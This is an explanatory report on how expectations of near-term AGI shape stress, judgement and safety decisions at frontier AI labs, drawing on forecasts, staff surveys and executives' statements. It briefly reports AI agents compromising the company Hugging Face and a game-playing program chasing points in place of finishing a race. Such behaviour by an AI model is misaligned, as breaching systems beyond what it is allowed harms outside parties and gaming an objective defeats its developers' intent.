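# How the expectation of imminent AGI affects people and decisions at frontier AI labs

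## Timelines, frontier labs and work stress: the background

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the people who work there expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, and some of them think it could end in catastrophe. These beliefs might change how people sleep, how long they work, which risks they accept and whether they speak up. The effect might also be small, since people often do ordinary jobs while holding frightening beliefs.

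This report concerns the researchers and engineers who build and train the models, the executives who decide what to train and release, and a smaller number of government testers, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who examine models before public release. According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, lab staff work with models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months ahead. All three groups therefore have evidence that outsiders lack and have few ways to check.

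### What AGI and timelines mean

AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. OpenAI defines it differently, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or a related milestone will arrive, and it is best given as a range of dates with probabilities. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2030 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several end points in common use, including the date when AI takes over AI research and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An engineer who says "two years" could mean either. The same number can affect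 two colleagues quite differently, because the first end point threatens their jobs while the second threatens everyone.

Some forecasts don't specify what would count as AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his October 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and didn't define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone would score that prediction a year later.

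### How far forecasts spread in 2026

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, stated the 2028 goal in October 2025, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described a system that would handle entire research projects by itself. It would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). The step before it was a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached that step by its own measurements. The 2028 target is the schedule OpenAI's researchers work to, but because a company's target is also partly advertising, it is less informative than a forecast with probabilities.

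The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has brought its forecasts forward fastest. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August update barely changed the dates. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, met roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all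 white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The main influence on them was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up so large that even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given it less than a 4% chance. The report is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

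In August the AI Futures Project described a simple model for calculating such dates from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder stage. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts that stage in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the group's corrected reading of surveys of Anthropic employees, the same calculation gives late 2027. Employees' impressions of how much faster they are working can therefore shift the date by half a year, and the group thinks those employees probably overestimate their speedup. The process is also somewhat circular, since lab staff read forecasts based partly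 on their own impressions.

All these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they describe how fast AI could arrive. The people who might choose to slow it are among those reading the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel of AI scientists, economists and forecasters with strong track records gives much later dates, but for a much more demanding milestone. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050,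 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (80% of 50%) than 50%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate.

The survey ended on May 11, six months before Lifland and colleagues revised their dates. By then, some of the panel's near-term forecasts were already becoming outdated. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

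Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, falls in between. In early 2026 its forecasters put a 25% chance on AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to a second-hand summary, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The platform's main AGI question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. The robotics requirement alone could put the date years after AI had transformed a software company.

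Different definitions explain part of the spread, and disagreement about evidence explains the rest. Mowshowitz accepts that progress has sped up but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI does in real work at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's own numbers give him some support. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which is far from replacing a research team. But that share had doubled from 23% in March, and the increase worries people with short timelines.

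Forecasters' track records don't settle whose AGI timeline is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all expected too little, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and accuracy about the next model doesn't guarantee accuracy about AGI. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and judged none of them especially reliable. Lab employees who plan around 2027 and those who plan around 2040 are both within the range of informed opinion. Finding out which is more typical inside the labs requires surveys of staff.

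### How work wears people down

The job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues proposed in 2001, is a widely used account in occupational psychology of how jobs exhaust people. It divides the features of a job into demands and resources. Demands take sustained effort, and include the volume of work, time pressure, long concentration and upsetting material. Resources, such as control over one's own work, support from colleagues and enough time, help a person meet the demands or recover from them.

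In this model, meeting each demand at work takes energy. With rest and adequate resources, a person recovers before the next one. If demands stay high, she starts the following day still tired and has to put more effort into the same output, and over months she becomes exhausted. A lack of resources causes a separate problem, because a person who can't influence her work or get help with it tends to stop caring about it. If both problems last long enough, she burns out. Tired people also make mistakes that someone must fix, which adds new demands, so an imbalance between demands and resources can sustain itself.

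Resources can also reduce the effect of a demand. If two engineers take the same number of night calls but only one can swap shifts, that engineer may end the year in much better condition.

Demerouti and colleagues tested the model on 374 workers in human services, industry and transport. High demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and scarce resources mainly to disengagement. None of those occupations is much like AI research, so applying the model to frontier labs is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

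In the model's terms, a short timeline adds demands, because more has to happen before the date, and takes away time, a resource that managers cannot restore if the forecast is right. Lab work may also be rich in other resources, such as autonomy, able colleagues and a strong sense of purpose. Coding agents are harder to classify as a demand or a resource. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents take over tedious work, and teams that used to hold office hours for stuck researchers now see fewer visitors. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so researchers still have to supervise the tasks they hand off. OpenAI measured usage and success rates, but not how researchers felt about the change.

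### Strain, conscience and safety

A stressor is a demand placed on a person, and strain is the person's reaction to it. Axios sketched a composite Anthropic data scientist who watches rapidly improving AI all day and spends nights and weekends discussing with friends whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. The constant exposure is the stressor. The data scientist is sometimes "spooked", which is a form of strain, as lost sleep would be. The same employee is also "often mesmerized", which illustrates how one stressor can produce both dread and fascination in the same person.

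Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, detachment from work and a reduced sense of effectiveness, caused by prolonged stress at work. Fatigue from one bad week before a release is not burnout. A safety researcher at a lab would be burned out if, after a year of rushed launches, she felt drained, had stopped caring what her evaluations found and doubted that they made any difference.

Moral distress is the strain of taking part in something one believes is wrong, or of being unable to do what one believes is right, and more rest does not cure it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation clearly shows a moral conflict, but it is harder to tell from a public post how much he suffered from it.

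Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can raise doubts or admit errors without being punished. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He was still employed there when he said this, which is some evidence that a senior person at Anthropic can say alarming things in public. It may be riskier for a junior engineer to object to her manager's launch date.

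Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals. After OpenAI's agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment, tightened its research environments and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Pausing is easier after a public incident, so a better indicator of safety culture is how staff respond in their ordinary work when a test result looks slightly odd a few days before a launch.

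### From expectation to decision

If the expectation of AGI does affect how labs behave, it probably does so in steps, first causing strain, then affecting workload, judgement, company decisions and finally safety culture. Any of these steps may not occur, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next.

| Link | What would have to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation to strain | A person feels fear, grief or urgency because she expects AGI soon | She welcomes AGI, or puts the thought aside and sleeps well |
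| Strain to workload | Urgency makes her or her team work longer | She cuts back or quits, or a product launch sets the hours anyway |
| Workload to judgement | Fatigue and time pressure make her weigh risks worse | She recovers, or the work is routine enough to survive tiredness |
| Judgement to company decisions | Her errors affect what the lab trains or releases | A colleague or outside tester catches them, or executives decide on other grounds |
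| Company decisions to safety culture | Repeated choices teach staff what wins when speed and safety conflict | Staff treat a choice as an exception, or push back |

Causation can also run the other way. Long hours can cause strain even in people who never think about AGI, and a lab with a weak safety culture may cause moral distress in people who were content when they joined. A third factor could also explain several of these links at once. The obvious candidate is competition between labs, which could lengthen hours and loosen release standards even if every employee expected AGI in 2060. Evidence for an effect of the expectation itself would be that people with short timelines behave differently from colleagues with long timelines under the same deadlines.

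The decisions at the end of the chain are also hard to judge, because their outcomes don't reliably show whether they were good. Suppose a lab skips a test and accepts a 5% chance of a serious accident for a trivial gain. Nineteen times out of twenty, nothing goes wrong and the people who skipped the test look sensible. Another lab might delay a model for a month over a warning sign that proves harmless, and look timid even though the delay was right given what it knew. The fair way to judge a decision is by the information available at the time, the options people considered and how they weighed them.

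An employee who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027 has not made a mistake just because 2028 arrives without it, but she has if she treated 30% as certainty and worked herself to exhaustion for a deadline that would probably pass without AGI. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it collapses when the crucial events come later.

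## What surveys of lab staff report

*The AI Expectations Gap*, published by Anthropic's research arm in October 2026, compares what Anthropic employees and US adults expect AI to be able to do and how they expect it to affect the economy. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees from August 9 to 12. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23 and weighted their answers to represent the country. NDTV reported that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

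### Expectations inside and outside Anthropic

A specialised system might make a Nobel-level discovery without being AGI. Google DeepMind researchers received part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that does little besides predict the shapes of proteins.

On average, Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28% of theirs. The median employee also thought that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. The two staff figures are compatible because Anthropic also employs lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reported that nine in ten employees thought AI would carry out a scientific study by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the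 public.

| Expectation or experience | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI carries out a scientific study by itself by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| Share of one's own work AI could do by 2030 (average) | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| AI could do at least 80% of one's own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (workers) |
| A task already takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (people who use AI at work) |
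| US unemployment in 2030 | Most expect more than 12% | Most expect about 8% or less (workers) |
| US economic growth in 2030, inferred from answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The typical Anthropic employee expects slightly faster economic growth and slightly higher unemployment than the most extreme scenario published by the company's own economists. In September 2026 they published a model of how AI might change US growth, wages and employment by 2030, and CNews' *Создатели Claude* (2026) summarised its three scenarios. In the most extreme one, which has no historical precedent, the economy grows by 15.4% a year and unemployment reaches 11.9%. The typical US adult's expectations are close to the middle scenario. The economists did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's researchers calculated the survey's growth figures from other answers, so an employee whose answers imply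 17.1% growth may never have considered that number and might reject it on seeing it.

Staff were much more optimistic about their own employer. About 95% expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year, although the company reported separately that junior people make up a sharply smaller share of its technical hires. Many employees therefore seem to expect mass unemployment in the country but more hiring at their own company. These figures don't measure whether employees are worried, and someone who expects AI to make great discoveries by 2030 may be looking forward to it. Those who are worried are probably less concerned about next year's salary than about other people or the longer term.

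Staff and the public largely agree about current AI. About a quarter of each group thought that a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to models therefore can't explain the gap, since people with better models should also rate current AI more highly. But this overlooks that lab staff see how much each model improves on the last, months before outsiders do. After seeing several such improvements, they could easily agree with the public about current AI but disagree about 2030. The same pattern would appear if Anthropic hired people who already believed in fast progress.

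Outside Anthropic, too, people who use AI more expect more of it. Morning Consult asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Of Americans who had never tried AI tools, 28% expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly use AI at work and 96% of Anthropic staff. Heavy use might account for part of the gap, though enthusiasts are also more likely to become heavy users. Occupation seems to explain less. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, and the regular users among them expected 40%, still far below 75%.

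More than half of Anthropic's employees probably didn't answer the poll. The company had about 3,000 employees in December 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). If that had still been the number in August 2026, 44% of them would have answered, but the true share was probably lower because Anthropic was still hiring. The people who didn't answer may have been more sceptical. But even if only half of them expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure for the whole company would be about 68%, or 59% if the workforce had doubled to 6,000. Non-response could therefore exaggerate the gap with the public considerably, but it is unlikely to have created it.

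### What engineers said about their own work

A year earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had studied a smaller group of staff in more detail, surveying 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic 2025). On average they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. For the rest, they had to guide the model and check its output.

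In interviews, several engineers worried about losing their skills. An engineer who looks for a bug by hand also reads unrelated code and learns how the whole system fits together. She misses that when Claude goes straight to the bug, as it often does. Anthropic's researchers called this a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work takes the same skills that engineers may lose by relying on it. One interviewee worried more about this supervision problem than about personal decline. Another admitted to getting rusty but didn't mind, reasoning that the skills would come back if anyone ever needed them.

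Others talked about their future. One described the job as "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to eventually "make me and many others irrelevant". An engineer who had programmed for 25 years called it "the end of an era". But someone else had expected to feel scared or bored by this point and was excited instead, having discovered that they had enjoyed the results and not the coding itself.

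Some of the losses were social. Employees had begun taking their questions to Claude first, and one senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but acknowledged that they now learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together. In the job demands-resources model, support from colleagues helps protect people from strain, so those who did notice a change may have lost some of that protection just as their work was changing fastest.

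These interviews are good evidence that some lab engineers felt loss and uncertainty in 2025, but weaker evidence that the expectation of AGI caused those feelings. A translator or an illustrator whose employer adopts AI might describe the same grief without having any view about AGI. Only the remarks about AI doing everything concern the longer term. Anthropic's researchers also reported what "some" or "many" people said without counting them. Their colleagues were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

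The researchers posted the survey in internal chat channels, which brought in 68 responses, and messaged 207 people directly, of whom 64 replied (31%). They then interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably quicker to take part, as Anthropic acknowledged. The first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, so the answers weren't anonymous.

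### Sixteen employees and a safety judgement

In February 2026 Anthropic used a much smaller staff survey to help judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. A model that could do so might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control and would need stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

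The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model disclosed that five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

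METR reviewed this part of the report and published two versions of its assessment in May. The original version assesses the risk report as METR received it. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allows for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. One correction changed the count, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing.

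METR's most serious objections were about the answer options and the respondents' ability to judge. Fifteen people who each see a 1% chance would tick the same box as fifteen who each see a 45% chance, although the second result would be alarming. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubted that staff can accurately estimate how AI affects their work, and especially how much more a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

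METR considered the wording and the follow-up less serious. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. An employee may well soften her answer when a colleague messages to ask whether she really meant it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

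Even if all 16 had given the same answer, that would show little about what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. If 17% of staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still include no dissenters about one time in 20, and there is no sign that these 16 were chosen at random. The share of staff who think a model is safe is also not the same as the probability that it is safe, because colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal messages can all be wrong together.

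METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its first review that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, though Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way and redacted nothing.

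Researchers who work with a model every day know things about their jobs that no benchmark covers, so if 12 of the 16 surveyed had said that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, Anthropic would have had good reason to investigate. A "no" is much less informative, because respondents may not have tried the model on the right tasks or with the right tools.

Their estimates of their own productivity also warrant some caution. According to SmarterX, the same 16 people reported gains of 30% to 700%. Some of that range may reflect real differences between their tasks, but software developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

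The wording of a productivity question also makes a large difference. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the labs, and asked how much AI had increased both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. People had presumably used AI for many quick extra tasks that weren't worth much. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that they gave lower estimates because they know the research on overestimation.

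Later figures from Anthropic show a similar discrepancy. According to The State of AI, the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model than Opus 4.6, raised their output about fourfold. Yet Webull reported that in August the company did not believe its AI research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. Both could be true, since a researcher who writes four times as much code may still have to wait for computing power or a decision. That month Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. With fewer useful tests, future decisions may rely more on staff opinions, which would make any bias in them matter more.

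### How wider groups compare

Surveys of AI experts can't substitute for surveys of lab staff, because few of the respondents work at the labs. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, but only nine came from frontier AI companies, or 4% of those who stated what kind of organisation they worked for.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The team concluded that AI researchers are more "normal" than their public image, and that their views of the risks are surprisingly close to the public's. Each person could name only one worry, so the 3% excludes those who take extinction seriously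 but worry more about surveillance or jobs. For studying stress, though, an open question has an advantage over asking for probabilities. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance when asked may rarely think about it otherwise, in which case it probably causes her little stress.

People who work on AI safety give very different answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field answered a survey before a summit on existential risk and agreed to the release of their answers. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median date for AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Most of them already considered the danger serious enough to devote their careers to it, so their estimates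 are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

In the same survey, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of 0.25). If lab staff are similar, a manager who knows that an engineer expects AGI in 2028 still knows very little about whether she expects it to end badly. Researchers studying strain would therefore have to ask staff about both timelines and risk.

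An older poll shows how strongly a company's purpose can select for its employees' beliefs. Conjecture, which was founded to work on AI safety in the expectation of short timelines, polled its staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 80%. Conjecture had recruited for work that makes most sense to people who already fear AI, so the result would probably have been similar whether or not that fear was justified. Anthropic is far larger and employs people for many other reasons, but its founders were also worried about AI, and some of its staff joined because they shared that worry.

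### Who answers, and who has already left

It is hard to tell how working at a lab affects people's expectations, because a lab such as Anthropic may attract people who already expect rapid progress. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later could help separate the effect of the work from the effect of hiring. If their forecasts had moved much further than those of comparable engineers elsewhere, the work itself would be the likely cause.

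Employers also have an interest in the answers. TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic sells AI in a market where a company's value depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. A poll in which nine in ten employees foresee Nobel-level discoveries is useful publicity, whatever the motive for conducting it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, gave reporters a different reason for publishing the results. He said the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside it may show what is coming elsewhere. The results may serve both purposes, and this doesn't mean the staff answered dishonestly.

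Employees who own shares in their company have a similar interest. An engineer whose savings depend on Anthropic's success has a reason to believe in fast progress, and she may not notice its influence. Friends at work, professional status and the years she has spent in the career may influence her more than money does. Comparing staff who hold a lot of equity with staff who hold little would show how much the money matters, if the comparison controlled for seniority. People who joined early tend to have both more equity and stronger convictions.

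These pressures can bias answers in opposite directions. When Anthropic asks its staff about 2030, high expectations make both the product and the employee's choice of career look good. When it asks whether a particular model has crossed a safety threshold, an employee who answers yes may create months of extra work and delay a release. The same person could therefore overstate what AI will do in four years and understate what it can do now, without lying in either case. Readers who want to correct for the bias have to work out its direction separately for each question.

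Fear of being identified is a greater problem for questions about distress than for questions about economic growth. An employee risks little by telling her employer that she expects 17% growth, but saying that she can't sleep, or that she thinks the company's next model might kill people, could affect her next promotion, or she might believe it could. Removing names from a questionnaire doesn't always make it anonymous. The 2025 form also asked for team, starting date and number of direct reports, which together would identify most people on a team of eight. Anthropic's researchers recommended collecting answers anonymously in future.

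The staff under the most strain are also the most likely to be missing from a survey, because they may have left. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are badly strained, and that half of them leave within a year, along with a tenth of the others. If the lab hires nobody in that time, 100 strained people remain in a workforce of 820. A perfect survey would show that the strained share had fallen from 20% to 12%, although no one's condition had improved. Resignations over principle skew surveys of belief in the same way. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, could have answered the August poll but not one conducted a month later.

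Exhausted people who stay may not answer either, because a questionnaire is easy to skip after a long day. A poll open for four days in August will also miss many people on leave, including sick leave. But unhappy employees sometimes welcome the chance to complain, so low participation can make stress look either lower or higher than it is. A lab could check for this by comparing the first people to respond with those who respond only after several reminders, since the late responders are probably similar to people who never respond.

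### The missing measure of strain

None of the staff results above measures stress. NDTV's account of the 2026 poll covers capabilities, work and the economy, but not fear or wellbeing. Of the 24 questions in the 2025 questionnaire, the closest to the subject is about how much of the work done with Claude the respondent would not have enjoyed doing alone. The average answer was 44%, which suggests that Claude was taking over a fair amount of drudgery. The questionnaire has no questions about sleep, working hours, exhaustion, or whether staff trust the company's internal channels for raising safety concerns.

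The first *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would take people's jobs and 56% feared people would come to depend on it for their thinking. Asking staff the same questions would be cheap and would show whether people who build AI share these fears, but not how much the fears trouble them.

To find out whether its staff are unusually burned out, a lab would need a validated scale, a set of questions that researchers have already tested against other signs of burnout. The questions typically cover how often people feel drained by work or indifferent to it. People in other occupations have answered the same questions, so a lab could compare its scores with those of hospital doctors or of programmers at an ordinary software company. If only the lab's scores were high, that would suggest that something about the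 lab was wearing people down, but not whether the cause was the expectation of AGI.

To separate the effects of expecting AGI soon from those of overwork, a survey would have to ask the same people when they expect AGI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what hours and deadlines they work to. Exhaustion might make people gloomier about the future, so the survey would have to follow them over time to see which came first. An outside body would need to hold the answers and keep contacting people after they resign.

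## How researchers and executives describe the strain

Without survey data on stress, the main evidence is what lab staff and executives say about themselves. Felix Hill, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a detailed early account, *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, in October 2024. He traced the stress of AI research to rivalry between companies, sudden wealth, secrecy and the feeling that one scientist could no longer contribute much. He mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction, and most of what troubled him could have happened in a field that didn't expect AGI soon.

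Hill also disclosed that he was in a psychiatric hospital in April 2023 after acute psychosis. His mother died the same month after a long illness. For the next year and a half, he had severe anxiety and depression. He thought stress was probably an important factor in the psychosis. He was grateful for his employer's support and had begun to feel better by the time he wrote the essay.

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers and executives spoke more directly about AGI. They described several distinct stressors, and a person can suffer from one without the others.

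### Responsibility for a possible catastrophe

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that he was "deeply afraid" and felt a lot of responsibility for his own role and his company's (*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, 2025). His fear has a technical basis in a problem he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. A program that had learned to play a boat-racing game earned points by hitting certain targets, so it circled the same few endlessly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark argued that language models have the same problem, because what a model learns to pursue can still differ from what its developers meant. Meanwhile, models have become good enough to help build their successors.

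A better model brings Clark no relief, because it is also evidence that AGI is close, and that frightens him. He has often phoned Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, early in the morning or late at night to say he is worried that Amodei keeps being right, and Amodei answers that there is very little time. Clark praised the coding ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before his speech, but was disturbed that it more often seemed aware that it was a tool.

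Sam Altman has described his own worry several times. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he hadn't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched almost three years earlier (Roytburg, 2025). In February 2026 he said he expected "takeoff", AI's move from roughly human ability to far beyond it, to be faster than he had originally thought, and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*).

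Executives rarely say so plainly that a shorter timeline caused them strain. But in the same interview Altman called AGI "pretty close" and suggested that OpenAI already had better models than the public did, claims that would also appeal to investors.

### Moral distress and powerlessness

Clark is afraid of the technology but still expects people to find a solution together. Some researchers suspect that their own work does harm. The Financial Times reported on such complaints on September 22, 2026, and its report was summarised by the South Korean broadcaster SBS and the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The account below relies on those summaries, so it is second-hand, and most of the people in it are anonymous.

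According to SBS, a Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that many people were confused and were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. The employee described a feeling of losing control and of building something truly harmful. The example was an April dispute in which Google staff objected to the use of AI models in classified military work for the US Department of Defense. The employee considered work on AI systems a risk to mental health because nobody knows how others will use the technology.

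This uncertainty makes it hard to act on one's conscience. An engineer who writes targeting software knows what it is for and can refuse, but improving a general model's reasoning contributes to tutoring, medicine and military planning at the same time, so an engineer can't withdraw from one without withdrawing from all.

The same employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. People often cope with a frightening problem by working on it, but this stops helping once they no longer believe the work can succeed. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* reported that the sociologist Sherry Turkle compared distress about AI to depression about climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong but feel that action is futile. Turkle was describing people in general, whereas lab researchers have more influence over AI than almost anyone else. But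 they also know that a colleague or a rival could do the work they refuse. Resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, doesn't stop the race.

Some beliefs common in the industry could ease the guilt. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that many of them expect mass job losses and keep building anyway. Their reasons include optimism about the long run, the wish to secure their own future and the belief that the technology is coming whatever they do. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable has less reason to feel guilty about building it, but may also feel more powerless because she has less reason to think she can change the outcome.

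### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

The Financial Times also reported, according to SBS's summary, that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken sick leave for stress and were receiving counselling. Unnamed sources described burnout and low morale, which they blamed on tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly AI was improving and spreading. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* repeated this explanation and the report of stress leave but did not mention the counselling.

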